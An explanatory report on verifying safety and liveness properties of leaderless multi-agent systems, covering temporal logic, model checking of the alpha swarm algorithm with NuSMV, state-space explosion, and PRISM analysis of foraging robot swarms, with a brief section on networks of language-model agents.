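# Verifying Safety Properties of Decentralised Multi-Agent AI Systems

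## Leaderless systems and what it means to verify them

A decentralised, or leaderless, multi-agent system is a group of robots or computer programs in which no member directs the others or sees the state of the whole. Each member, called an agent, senses what is near it, decides, and acts by its own rule. Swarms of small robots and some networks of AI programs work this way. Verifying such a system means showing, by proof or calculation, that the group will behave as its designers require. However, designers can only write rules for individual agents, and most of what they care about is how the group behaves.

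A group of three robots can fail to stay together even when every robot obeys its rule at every step. Suppose each robot drives forward at the same speed and detects others only at short range. A robot that loses sight of all the others turns round and drives back. When it detects another robot again, it turns left or right and carries on. This rule keeps two robots together if they move in step, because they lose contact at the same moment, both turn round, and meet again. It can fail with three. Suppose two robots travel north, one behind the other, while a third starts beside them and heads south. After one step the third robot is alone, so it turns and follows. The first two can still detect each other, so their rule doesn't make them turn or slow down, and the third robot trails two squares behind them for ever. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield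 and colleagues, 2012) reports this run, which was found by a program that searches all the behaviours of a small model of the group.

Staying together is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole group and arises (or fails to arise) from the robots' interaction, without being written into any single robot's rule. Swarm designers want emergent properties, although in most engineering they are bugs, as Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) remark in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*. According to Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, designers often get these properties by trial and error, programming individual robots, watching the swarm and adjusting. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm when they wrote, so experience with verifying swarms comes from models,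 simulations and research demonstrations.

Software agents show the same gap. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, early 2026) describes 16 copies of the Claude model writing a compiler with no copy in charge. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, called a lock, to a shared folder. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous task, each of them hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, although nobody had instructed any agent to do that.

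### Safety, liveness and the parts of a verification

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. For a swarm, "no two robots ever collide" is a safety property, and "every robot that loses the group finds it again" is a liveness property, which the three robots above violate. For Carlini's agents, "no two agents ever hold the lock on the same task" is a safety property, and "every agent that takes a lock eventually releases it" is a liveness property. "Safety" is narrower here than in everyday use, so even a swarm whose robots never move satisfies the collision property.

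Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard formal definition of the distinction between safety and liveness. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has a property if all its runs are in the set. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it eventually stops".

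Safety and liveness are proved differently. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one usually looks for a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever. Tripakis's university lecture slides, *Formal Specification* (2019), describe the evidence of failure as a finite error trace for safety and an infinite one for liveness.

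Verification requires a model, a specification and a procedure for comparing them. The model describes the states the system can be in and the steps between them. The specification states the required property in a formal language. The procedure may be a proof or a model checker, which is a program that searches every behaviour of the model for a violation. Even a faultless procedure cannot make up for a weak model or specification. For example, Dixon and colleagues specified that each robot in a swarm must be in contact with at least one other infinitely often. They noted that a swarm of four could satisfy this after splitting into two pairs that never meet, even though a designer who wants the swarm to stay together would not intend that.

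### A toy system checked by hand

Take two software agents, A and B, that both want to edit one file, again and again. A lock lets in one at a time. The whole group has four conceivable states:

| State | A | B | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | waiting | waiting | s1, s2 |
| s1 | editing | waiting | s0 |
| s2 | waiting | editing | s0 |
| s3 | editing | editing | s1, s2 |

This is a transition system. Stating properties of its runs requires temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The two main operators are G and F. G p means that p holds in this state and every later one ("always"), and F p means that p holds now or at some later point ("eventually"). Combined, G F p means that p holds infinitely often. The robots' contact requirement has this form.

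The safety property G ¬(A edits ∧ B edits) means that A and B never edit at the same time. We check this by finding every state the system can reach. From s0 it can go to s1 or s2, and from either of those it can only return to s0. It can never reach s3, where both edit, so the property holds in every run, including infinite ones.

The liveness property is F (B edits). To check it, we look for a run that avoids every state in which B edits. Removing s2 and s3 leaves s0 and s1, each with a step to the other. The run s0, s1, s0, s1, … is therefore possible, in which A takes the lock every time and B waits for ever. This run is a counterexample, and a model checker would return it. The run is a loop, and from every point on it B could still get to edit later.

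Strict turn-taking fixes the fault. It splits s0 into "both waiting, A next" and "both waiting, B next", so the four reachable states form a single cycle and both properties hold. Removing the lock instead adds steps from s1 and s2 to s3, and the safety property fails after two steps, along the path s0, s1, s3.

The repaired system still assumes that whichever agent holds the lock will release it. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, reports that language-model agents sharing a coordination file held locks for too long and sometimes forgot to release them. In the toy model, forgetting adds a step from s1 back to s1, so B can wait forever even under turn-taking. The earlier proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to agents that behave like Lin's.

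### Models with chance

It is often useful to know how likely a failure is. A Markov chain is a transition system in which the probabilities for the next step are fixed and depend only on the current state. Suppose that in s0 a fair coin decides whether A or B gets the lock. The run in which A always wins still exists, but the probability that A wins n times in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so B eventually edits with probability 1. Now suppose that each time A takes the lock, it has a one-in-ten chance of never releasing it. Let x be the probability that B ever edits, starting from s0. B gets the lock on the first flip with probability 0.5. Otherwise A gets it, and the system returns to s0 with probability 0.9. Hence x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × x, which gives x = 10/11, or about 0.91.

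In a leaderless group, nobody sets the order in which agents act, and there may be no sound basis for assigning probabilities to that order. A Markov decision process leaves such choices open. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines it as a model in which each state offers a set of actions, and each action has its own probabilities for what comes next. In the paper's small example, a robot on a grid can try to move east or southeast. If it tries east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. A strategy is a rule for picking actions, and once a strategy is fixed, the process behaves like a Markov chain. To verify that the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, the checker must show that the bound holds under every strategy, which in effect means computing the minimum probability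 across all strategies.

In the toy system with the forgetful A, the worst case is that the open choice always picks A, so B edits with probability 0. If neither agent may take the lock more than twice in a row, the worst strategy picks A twice and then has to pick B, so B edits with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The result therefore depends on which orders of events the modeller allows. This mixture of chance and unknown timing is common in distributed computing, and Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, call decision processes ideally suited to randomised algorithms in which many processes run at once.

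### Four kinds of guarantee

The hand check above gave a proof for a fixed number of agents. It covers every run of a two-agent system but doesn't cover three agents, and the robots that stay together in pairs but not in threes show why this matters. Model checkers produce proofs for a fixed number of agents automatically, though the number of group states multiplies with each added agent. A proof for any number of agents is far stronger, but no procedure can decide for every kind of system whether a property holds at every group size. Each method for proving this therefore has to restrict what the agents are or how they interact.

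A probability is a weaker guarantee. A tool can compute it from the whole model, as in the sum for x, or estimate it by statistical model checking, which generates random runs and puts an error bound on the fraction that satisfy the property. By a standard bound, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to come within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the system. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that sampling works best when the model leaves no choices open and the property concerns a limited period of time. A decision process leaves choices open, so a tool can't sample runs until someone picks a strategy for making those choices, and that strategy may not be the worst one.

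Runtime verification checks a real system's behaviour against the specification while the system runs. Farrell and colleagues point out that if the monitor also confines a robot to safe behaviour, only the monitor needs to be verified, which leaves less to prove. The monitor covers only the current run. Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, it can detect a safety violation when it occurs, but it can never establish from a finite observation that a liveness property has failed, since B might still get the file tomorrow. Engineers get round this by setting a deadline, because "B edits within ten minutes" is a safety property. In a leaderless group, they must also find a way to give the monitor a view of the whole group, which no agent has.

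Simulation offers neither kind of proof. The robots' rule had been tested in simulations, typically with 40 robots and 10,000 seconds of movement, but Dixon and colleagues observe that each simulation follows a tiny number of paths through a practically infinite space. A failed run shows that the simulated system can fail, but clean runs are much weaker evidence that it can't. A fault that occurs in three runs in a thousand has about a one in twenty chance of never appearing in a thousand independent runs. For this reason Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judge testing and simulation insufficient on their own for autonomous robots. However, simulation can include larger groups, noise and smooth movement that a model checker has to leave out, and it can test the model itself. Dixon and colleagues replayed their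 counterexamples in a simulator and saw robots fail in the same way, which made it less likely that the simplifications in the model had produced the fault.

### Networks of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The model reads the history so far and picks an action, such as running a web search or a piece of code. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the history, and the cycle repeats. Several such agents form a network when they exchange messages or work on shared files.

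*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classifies these networks by who may send messages to whom. In a centralised network, an orchestrating agent is linked to each of the others. It divides the task among them, checks progress and decides when to stop. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agent behaviour, counts this among the most widely used designs in practice. The design also makes inspection easier, because the orchestrator's messages amount to a running summary of the whole system's state. In a decentralised network, every agent can message every other and none has final authority. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) cites CAMEL, an early system in which agents in assigned roles talk as peers, and warns that such systems can fall into endless dialogue, which is a liveness failure of the same kind as the loop between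 s0 and s1.

Experience with the leaderless design is mixed. Lin began with agents of equal rank. Twenty of them slowed to the output of one to three, mostly because they waited for locks, and they avoided large tasks and made small, safe changes instead. He then switched to planners that assign work to workers. Carlini kept his agents leaderless, and they finished a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux. His agents locked single tasks, whereas Lin's competed for one coordination file, which may explain part of the difference. But the models and projects also differed, and each account is one engineer's report on his own system.

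Controlled comparisons do not consistently favour one design either. Kim and colleagues held tools, prompts and computing budget equal and found that, compared with a single agent, decentralised groups did 74.5% better on financial analysis and centralised groups did 80.8% better. On web browsing, decentralised groups gained 9.2% and centralised groups gained almost nothing. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, both did much worse than a single agent. The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold without central checking and 4.4-fold with it. The 17.2 figure is for agents that never communicate, and it measures extra work in the execution logs rather than the rate of failed tasks, which rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

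The division between centralised and leaderless systems is not sharp either. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied coordination from full central control to none by changing the size of the delegated pieces and how often they went to a leaderless branch, where the agent holding a piece could do it, split it or pass it on. In five of six settings, some intermediate level of control scored higher on average than both extremes. A verifier will therefore often encounter hybrids, with an orchestrator at the top and peers below it.

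Each robot's controller is a diagram with a handful of states, which a modeller can copy. A language-model agent's next action depends on its history of messages and results, through a model that nobody can write out as a table of steps. This difference affects every method above. Anyone building a transition system for a group of these agents must decide where to guess a probability, where to leave the choice open and accept the worst case, and what to leave out.

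## Checking every behaviour of two and three robots that must stay together

A modeller who can copy every robot's controller exactly must still choose a formal language for describing the group, and in the early 2000s there was no agreed choice. NASA faced this question while planning the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), a concept mission in which about 1,000 spacecraft, each weighing roughly a kilogram, would survey the asteroid belt. About 80% would be workers carrying one instrument each. The others would be messengers and "rulers" that direct groups of workers, so ANTS was not strictly leaderless. The planners expected to lose 60 to 70% of the craft, and engineers might be unable to see or correct software errors after launch.

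Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues (2004), in *Properties of a formal method for prediction of emergent behaviors*, specified part of the mission, mainly the behaviour of a single ruler, in four formal languages. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) describes programs that run side by side and pass messages over channels. It is good at exposing race conditions, errors that depend on the order of events, but offers no way to analyse the group's behaviour. Unity Logic treats actions as logical statements and supports proofs, but does not represent why an agent picks one action over another. X-Machines are state machines with a memory, so they can track a craft's changing goals, but they help little in predicting what several craft will do together. WSCCS (Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems), which researchers had already used to model social insects, gives each action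 a frequency and a priority.

WSCCS came closest to predicting group behaviour. With the frequencies the team assigned, a single ruler craft in the long run spends a third of its time communicating, a third reasoning and a third processing data. But for a group of rulers, the team multiplied the individual weights together, which leaves out the effects of one ruler's actions on another, and those effects produce emergent behaviour. WSCCS also lacked a memory for goals and had no effective tools for more than two agents. Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues later concluded in *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems* that none of the four languages was sufficient alone, and proposed merging them. Dixon and colleagues point out that the NASA work did not include full verification experiments.

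### The alpha algorithm and its first specification

In 2005 Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied temporal logic to a swarm that had no rulers. Its robots used the alpha algorithm, which is the rule behind the three robots at the start of this report. The robots know neither their own positions nor anyone else's. They have only short-range radio and a collision sensor, and each follows these steps:

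1. Drive forward, and keep broadcasting a short message to find out how many other robots are in range.
2. If that number falls below a threshold, α, assume that you are leaving the swarm, turn through 180° and drive back.
3. When the number recovers, turn in a random direction and drive on.
4. If the collision sensor detects something, steer around it.

The random turn stops the swarm from collapsing in on itself. A larger α gives a smaller, denser swarm.

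Winfield and colleagues wrote each robot's rule as a formula and joined the formulas with "and", adding a clause that exactly one robot acts at a time. They also specified two properties they wanted to emerge. The first is that, infinitely often, every robot has a neighbour, written G F (every robot is in contact). The second is that, from some point on, every robot has at least k neighbours, which has the form F G. To keep the formulas manageable, they put the robots on a grid with four possible headings, set α to 1 and left out collision avoidance. An initial trial with an automatic theorem prover worked after they fixed the number of robots and the grid size, but they did not report whether either property held.

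### A model small enough to search

In 2012, Dixon, Winfield and two colleagues obtained a verdict on a similar model using NuSMV, a freely available model checker. The robots move on an n × n grid with at most one robot in each square. Each robot faces north, south, east or west and moves one square per step. The grid wraps around, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom and can drive north for ever in a finite model. A robot detects others in the eight squares around it, and α is again 1.

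Each robot also has one of two modes. In "forward" mode it drives straight on while it has contact. If it has lost contact, it turns round, drives back and switches to "coherence" mode. In coherence mode it drives straight on until it has contact again, then turns left or right at random and returns to forward mode. If the square ahead is occupied, the robot keeps its heading and sidesteps, or backs away if both sides are occupied too. The robots may start with any headings and in any positions that leave them all connected.

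The specification requires each robot to be in contact infinitely often. For two robots, it is G F con₁ ∧ G F con₂, where con₁ means that robot 1 has at least α others in range. This is a liveness property, so a counterexample must be an infinite run. In a finite model, this can be a loop in which some robot is never in contact, which proves that the specification fails. A simulation of a robot trailing the others for an hour only suggests a failure, because the robot could still regain contact later.

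### The effect of timing

A modeller must also decide who moves when. Dixon and colleagues tried four schemes, with two robots on grids from 5×5 to 8×8 and three robots on 5×5 and 6×6 grids. The results were the same on every grid:

| Timing | Order of moves | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | Any order, as long as each robot keeps getting turns | Fails | Fails |
| Non-strict turn-taking | Each robot moves once per round, in an order that may change | Fails | Fails |
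| Strict turn-taking | Each robot moves once per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| Synchrony | All robots move at once | Holds | Fails |

The failure under strict turn-taking comes from a short delay between the robots' reactions. Suppose two robots face north in neighbouring columns, with robot 2 one row ahead. Robot 2 moves first and is now two rows ahead, out of range. Robot 1, now alone, turns south and drives one row, which widens the gap to three. Robot 2 then turns south and closes the gap to two. Both keep driving south for ever, with the gap alternating between three rows and two. Each robot follows its rule correctly, but robot 1 drives away before robot 2 can turn back.

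Under synchrony this can't happen to two robots, because they turn back in the same step. Unless one has had to sidestep, each retraces its last move, which brings them back into range.

Dixon and colleagues expected fair asynchrony to be the realistic choice, since robots share no clock and their motors differ slightly. They changed their minds after reading the counterexamples. Under fair asynchrony, one robot can take hundreds of steps while another stands still. Under turn-taking, a robot may have to wait for the others to move before it can react to losing them. Real robots drive at almost the same speed and check their contacts several times within one movement step, so two robots that lose each other react at nearly the same moment.

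Choosing an assumption after seeing which one gives the better answer is risky, but here the choice has a physical reason that engineers can check on the robots themselves. The results also count against the 2005 specification's argument that letting one robot act at a time does no harm because the formula covers every possible order of moves. Those orders include some that no real swarm would follow, and these are enough to make the property fail.

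Synchrony can be unrealistic too, because it lets two robots swap squares, which real robots cannot do. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues therefore excluded it from their study of the alpha algorithm, *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015). They also built a new model of the algorithm, with explicit collision avoidance and a record of how many contacts each robot had before. In that model, two robots on a 5×5 grid stay in touch under strict turn-taking, the opposite of what Dixon and colleagues found. Antuña and colleagues think their version is closer to the algorithm's intention, but say that the difference needs further investigation.

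None of the four schemes describes robots whose speeds differ by a few per cent, which is probably the realistic case. The positive result for two robots therefore depends on how one models time and collisions. The negative result for three robots on a 5×5 grid depends much less on these choices, since it appears under all four schemes and in both models.

### How the third robot gets lost

NuSMV returned this counterexample for three synchronous robots on a 5×5 grid. Each pair of numbers is a column and a row, and driving north adds one to the row.

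| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 3's situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), north | (0,1), north | (1,0), south | In contact with both |
| 1 | (0,1), north | (0,2), north | (1,4), south | Alone |
| 2 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north | Has turned round, still alone |
| 3 | (0,3), north | (0,4), north | (1,1), north | Alone |
| 7 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north | Same as step 2 |

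At step 1 robot 3 drives off the bottom edge and reappears in row 4. At step 2 it is back where it started, but the other two have moved on and it is two rows behind robot 1. All three now drive north at the same speed. Five steps later every robot is in the same square as at step 2, with the same heading and mode, so these five steps repeat for ever.

The wrap-around could have distorted this result. At step 2, robot 3 is also two rows ahead of robot 2, counting across the edge of the grid. On a 4×4 grid it would be only one row ahead and would regain contact, which would not happen on an open floor. Dixon and colleagues avoided this by using grids of 5×5 or larger. They also proved that if a failing synchronous run would have the same contacts on an endless grid, it can be reproduced on every larger wrap-around grid. Such a failure on a 5×5 grid therefore also occurs on all larger grids.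 They proved no such theorem for successes, so the positive result for two robots applies only to the grids they checked.

In this run, robots 1 and 2 never lose contact and robot 3 never regains it, so no robot ever makes a random turn and the algorithm is certain to fail from this starting position. In the earlier toy system's lock, by contrast, B waited for ever only if A won every time, which has probability zero with a fair coin. In the new model by Antuña and colleagues, the counterexample for three robots on a 5×5 grid resembles the lock, because random decisions must keep going wrong for ever. NuSMV reports both kinds of run as failures. A model would have to include probabilities to show whether the second kind matters in practice.

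Dixon and colleagues trace the failure to a known weakness of the alpha algorithm, the bridge or cut-vertex problem. A bridge is a single link joining two parts of the swarm, and a cut-vertex is a robot whose removal would split the swarm in two. When such a connection breaks, the robots on either side may still have enough neighbours, so they don't react. The example in the table is not strictly a case of this, because robot 3 starts in contact with both of the others, but the underlying fault is the same. Each robot counts its neighbours without tracking who they are or whether they are still in touch with the rest. When robot 3 leaves, robots 1 and 2 each drop from two neighbours to one, which still meets the threshold.

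Changing the parameters did not help. With a radio range of two squares, three robots still failed on every grid from 6×6 to 8×8. With α raised to 2, so that each robot tries to keep both of the others in range, they failed on every grid from 5×5 to 8×8. In the counterexample for α = 2, the robots at one point form a line. The middle robot detects both of the others and drives on, while the two at the ends each detect only one and turn back. The three no longer react together and end up driving north with one robot out of range of both others. Nembrini, who devised the algorithm, had already identified the cut-vertex problem. His beta algorithm, which he and Winfield describe in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, addresses it by having each robot try to keep a number of shared neighbours.

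It is debatable how far these results apply to larger swarms. Researchers usually simulate the alpha algorithm with about 40 robots and α between 5 and 15, so three robots with α at 1 or 2 are an extreme case. Dixon and colleagues reply that very small swarms are a more demanding test than large ones, and that larger simulated swarms don't always stay together either. The way a swarm splits doesn't depend on its size, since any group whose members keep at least α neighbours among themselves can drive away from the rest without detecting the separation.

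### Splits that the specification allows

With α = 1, the formula that Dixon and colleagues checked can hold even when a swarm of four or more robots has split permanently, as long as no robot is alone. Winfield and colleagues noted that even their stronger property, which requires every robot to have at least k neighbours from some point on, allows the swarm to split into groups of k + 1, and that the alpha algorithm can produce such splits. With k = 4, forty robots could split into eight groups of five without violating the property.

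The formula has a different gap with three robots. It requires each robot to be in contact infinitely often, but the three need not be in contact at the same time. It therefore holds even if one robot shuttles for ever between two others that never come near each other. The 2005 version, G F (con₁ ∧ con₂ ∧ con₃), excludes this case, because if each of three robots has a neighbour at the same moment, contacts must link all three.

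These gaps don't weaken the negative result, since robots that fail an easy requirement also fail a harder one. They would matter if a model checker reported success for a larger swarm. A designer who wants a single swarm could specify instead that, infinitely often, a chain of contacts links every pair of robots. The same logic can express this for a fixed number of robots, though the formula gets longer with more robots.

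### Why the search stops at three robots

In this model a robot can be in any of n × n squares, with four headings and two modes, which gives n × n × 4 × 2 states. Each robot's state can combine with any state of the others, so r robots have about (n × n × 4 × 2)^r states. On a 5×5 grid one robot has 200 states, two have 200² = 40,000 and three have 200³ = 8 million. Forty robots don't fit on 25 squares. They need at least a 7×7 grid, where they have 392⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, states. This exponential growth in states as robots are added is called the state-space explosion.

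Adding a robot increases the number of states far more than enlarging the grid does. With three robots, going from a 5×5 to an 8×8 grid multiplies the number by about 17, while adding a fourth robot on the 5×5 grid multiplies it by 200. Timing has a smaller effect than a fourth robot. The model checker has to store whose turn it is, so non-strict turn-taking with three robots needs 21 times as many states as synchrony, or 2.8 billion on an 8×8 grid.

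The formula gives an upper limit, since the swarm can't reach every state. For three robots on an 8×8 grid under strict turn-taking, Antuña and colleagues found that about 1.1 million of 403 million states were reachable. NuSMV also stores whole sets of states in compressed form instead of listing each one. Even so, on a PC with 3 GB of memory, Dixon and colleagues needed less than a second for two synchronous robots and sometimes an hour or more for three. If the work grows in step with the number of states, a computer a thousand times faster could handle one more robot on a 5×5 grid, but not two more.

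Models without a grid also become harder to check as robots are added. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) treats swarms as hybrid systems, which combine continuous movement with discrete decisions. In one set of experiments, the checks for one and two robots succeeded in under a second. The runs with three robots each generated more than 10,000 nodes and stopped at 60 seconds without succeeding.

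### Leaving out states that differ only by position

Many states in the grid model are equivalent for checking whether the robots stay together. If the whole swarm shifts one square east, or rotates by 90°, every robot still has the same neighbours. Symmetry reduction means searching only one state from each equivalent set.

Antuña and colleagues did this by describing the swarm relative to one of its robots. In their encoding, the reference robot is always at (0,0) and always faces north. When it drives north, the model moves the other robots one square south. When it turns right, the model rotates the other robots' positions and headings to the left. The reference robot's only remaining variable is its mode, which has two values. Three robots on a 5×5 grid therefore have 2 × 200 × 200 = 80,000 states instead of 8 million. Each counterexample also represents every run that differs from it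 only in position and orientation. The relative and original encodings gave identical verdicts wherever the two were compared, which supports the claim that the new encoding preserves the property.

The time needed to check three robots on a 6×6 grid fell from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes, and the largest grid that the model checker could handle with three robots grew from 8×8 to 16×16. The gain in the number of robots was much smaller. With four robots on a 6×6 grid, the full check did not finish within the five-day limit. Antuña and colleagues then restricted the starting positions, and the model checker found a counterexample. This shows that the property fails for four robots, because one bad run from any permitted start refutes it. If the restricted search had found nothing, the property could still have failed from one of the excluded positions.

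Fixing one robot's position and heading helps much more with larger grids than with larger swarms, because it divides the number of states by 4n² however many robots there are, while each added robot multiplies it by 8n². The reduction factor is therefore only half the increase from one extra robot, and 10⁹² states become 10⁹⁰. The encoding also leaves a much larger symmetry unused. The robots are identical, so forty of them can trade places in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways without affecting whether the swarm stays together, but the model treats these arrangements as different states.

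## Counting robots instead of tracking each one in a foraging swarm

When robots are identical, a model can count how many are doing each thing instead of tracking each robot. Konur, Dixon and Fisher's *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (2010) used this idea to analyse swarms of 100 to 500 robots that collect food. The grid models of the alpha algorithm had covered only three or four robots.

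### The foraging robot

The robots search an arena for food, carry it to a shared nest and rest there. Food gives the swarm energy and searching uses it up, so a designer wants to know when the swarm as a whole gains. Liu, Winfield and Sa, in *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, condensed a nine-state robot controller into five main states, and added further states for robots that are steering around each other. Konur and colleagues took over the five main states from earlier work by the same group and left out the steering. In their version:

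- A searching robot finds food with probability γf in each time step and then tries to grab it. If it finds none within Ts steps, it heads home.
- A grabbing robot picks up the food with probability γg in each step. With probability γl it loses sight of the food, for example because another robot took it, and searches again. After Tg steps without success it heads home.
- A depositing robot takes Td steps to bring its food to the nest, and then rests.
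- A homing robot takes Th steps to return without food, and then rests.
- A resting robot waits Tr steps and then searches again.

Liu and colleagues compared their equations with simulations of eight robots. The predicted energy stayed close to the average of ten simulated runs, except at the slowest rate of food growth, where the two clearly differed. This supports the fuller model for a small swarm, but it is weaker support for a model of 500 robots that never get in each other's way.

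### From names to counts

One hundred labelled robots, each in one of five states, have 5¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. If only the number of robots in each state matters, there are 4,598,126. The robots can be drawn as 100 dots in a row, divided into five groups by four bars. The dots and bars fill 104 places, and choosing four of those places for the bars fixes all five counts. *Formal Analysis of Artificial Collectives using Parametric Markov Models* (Gainer, 2020) gives the general result that n robots with k states each have kⁿ labelled arrangements, but only as many possible sets of counts as there are ways to choose k − 1 places out of n + k − 1. Adding a 101st robot multiplies the number of labelled arrangements by five and increases the number of possible sets of counts by 4%.

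Even with counting, the time-outs make the model too large for Konur and colleagues' model checker. A robot that has rested for 49 steps will leave sooner than one that has just arrived, so the model has to count robots by state and by time spent there. Konur and colleagues set all five time-outs to 50 steps, which gives about 250 combinations of state and elapsed time. One hundred robots can be distributed across these combinations in roughly 3 × 10⁸⁹ ways, while Konur and colleagues estimate that their model checker can handle about 10¹⁰ states.

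They therefore also replaced chance with averages. Suppose 20 robots are searching and each has a one-in-ten chance of finding food in the next step. The number that succeed could be anything from 0 to 20, with a probability of 0.29 for exactly 2 and 0.12 for 0. In the averaged model it is always 2. The model uses difference equations, which calculate the next step's counts from earlier ones, to move these expected numbers between the five states, rounding fractions to whole robots.

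Rounding can matter when few robots are left in a state. If one robot is still searching and γf is 0.4, the expected number of finders is 0.4, which rounds to zero in every step, so under plain rounding the robot never finds anything. The probability that a real robot with that chance fails 50 times in a row is about 1 in 10¹¹. Gainer notes that such averaged equations, known as mean-field approximations, suit systems several orders of magnitude larger than the usual robot swarm.

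### PRISM and the logic PCTL

Konur and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The user describes a system with variables that have finite ranges and commands that change them. Each command has a condition for when it applies and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. PRISM builds a Markov chain from this description and solves equations like the one for the forgetful lock in the first section.

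The user states properties in PCTL (Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic). PCTL keeps "always" and "eventually" and adds "until", where p U q means that p holds at every step until q does. These go inside a probability operator, P, so P≥0.5 [F q] means that q eventually happens with probability at least 0.5. Writing F≤1000 q instead of F q means that q happens within 1,000 steps. PRISM also accepts P=? [F q], which returns the probability itself. For the forgetful lock, P=? [F (B edits)] would return 10/11.

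### The energy of the swarm

In the study's basic version, the swarm starts with 2,000,000 units of energy, and each step changes the total as follows:

E(t+1) = E(t) + 250 D(t) − 50 S(t) − 50 G(t) − 2 R(t) − 4 H(t)

Here S, G, R and H are the numbers of robots searching, grabbing, resting and homing, and D is the number that have just deposited food. At each step, a grabbing robot succeeds with probability 0.8 and loses sight of the food with probability 0.1. Konur and colleagues found that a swarm of 100 robots with a constant probability γf of finding food loses energy when γf is below 0.5 and gains energy when it is above 0.5.

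The energy balance for a single robot gives the same threshold. One food item provides 250 units of energy. The robot uses 100 units during fifty steps of rest and 50 units during one step of grabbing, which leaves 100 units, enough for two steps of searching. A robot searches for 1/γf steps on average, so it breaks even when γf = 0.5.

But this balance assumes that every grab succeeds immediately. With the study's probabilities, a robot needs on average 1.125 searches and 1.25 steps of grabbing per item, which raises the break-even point to about 0.64. Rounding may explain the difference, because when fewer than five robots are grabbing, a tenth of them rounds to zero and none loses the food. Konur and colleagues omitted their difference equations for lack of space, so readers cannot check this directly.

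In the basic version, the probabilities are constant, so no robot affects another, and the average gain of 500 robots is 500 times the gain of one, apart from rounding. Robots do interact in the study's variants. In one, resting robots set out again with probability (λd − h)/N, where N is the size of the swarm, d is the number of robots that have just delivered food, h is the number that have just come home without any, and λ is a parameter that the designer sets.

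### What 0.59, 0.31 and 0.99 measure

The study reports three probabilities from PRISM:

| Property | Settings covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From step 2,000 to step 10,000, energy is never below its starting level | 100 to 500 robots; γf from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Energy exceeds 3,000,000 at some time and also at the end, as food grows scarcer | 100 to 500 robots | 0.31 |
| After step 2,000, at least 10 robots are always searching (variant with λ) | 100 to 200 robots; λ from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.01 | 0.99 |

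Once the swarm size and the food probability γf are fixed, the counts in the averaged model follow a single path, and the property is either true or false on it. A value of 0.59 can therefore come only from the spread of settings. If PRISM gave every setting equal weight, 0.59 means that the swarm kept up its energy in 59% of the combinations of swarm size and γf, not that a given swarm has a 59% chance of doing so. Starting the range of γf at 0.3 instead of 0 would raise this figure without making any swarm more reliable.

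Konur and colleagues describe the query as covering "an arbitrary number of robots and food finding probability", which fits this reading, but they don't give the weights. They also take 0.59 as confirmation of the simulated energy curves. The agreement is rough, because the result would be about 0.50 if every swarm with γf of at least 0.5 succeeded and every other swarm failed.

Konur and colleagues introduce the second property as a conditional: if energy exceeds 3,000,000 at some time, it will be above that level at the end. But their formula holds exactly when energy is above 3,000,000 at the end, so a swarm that never reaches that level counts as a failure. Because the food supply follows a fixed schedule here, 0.31 would be a share of swarm sizes.

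The third result is harder to explain. Under the printed formula, d deliveries release at most λd resting robots on average. When λ is below 0.5, each round of deliveries sends out fewer than half as many robots, so searching soon dies out. About a third of the values of λ are in that range, so weighting them all equally could not give 0.99. Either the weights were unequal or the model differed from the printed formula. Konur and colleagues also interpret 0.99 as at least ten robots searching at "almost all time points", but that is a different quantity, because a run violates the property if the number searching drops below ten even briefly.

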